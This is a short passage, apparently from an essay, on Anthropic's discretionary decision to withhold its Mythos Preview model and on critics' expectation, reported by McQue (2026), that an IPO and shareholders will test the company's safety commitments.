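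Two months later Anthropic used that flexibility to withhold Mythos Preview, though its rules did not require it to. This was the cautious choice, but Anthropic kept the right to choose differently next time. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reported that critics expected the stock market to test the company's commitment to safety. Anthropic will have to decide whether to withhold each new model, and it now has shareholders who lose money when it waits.
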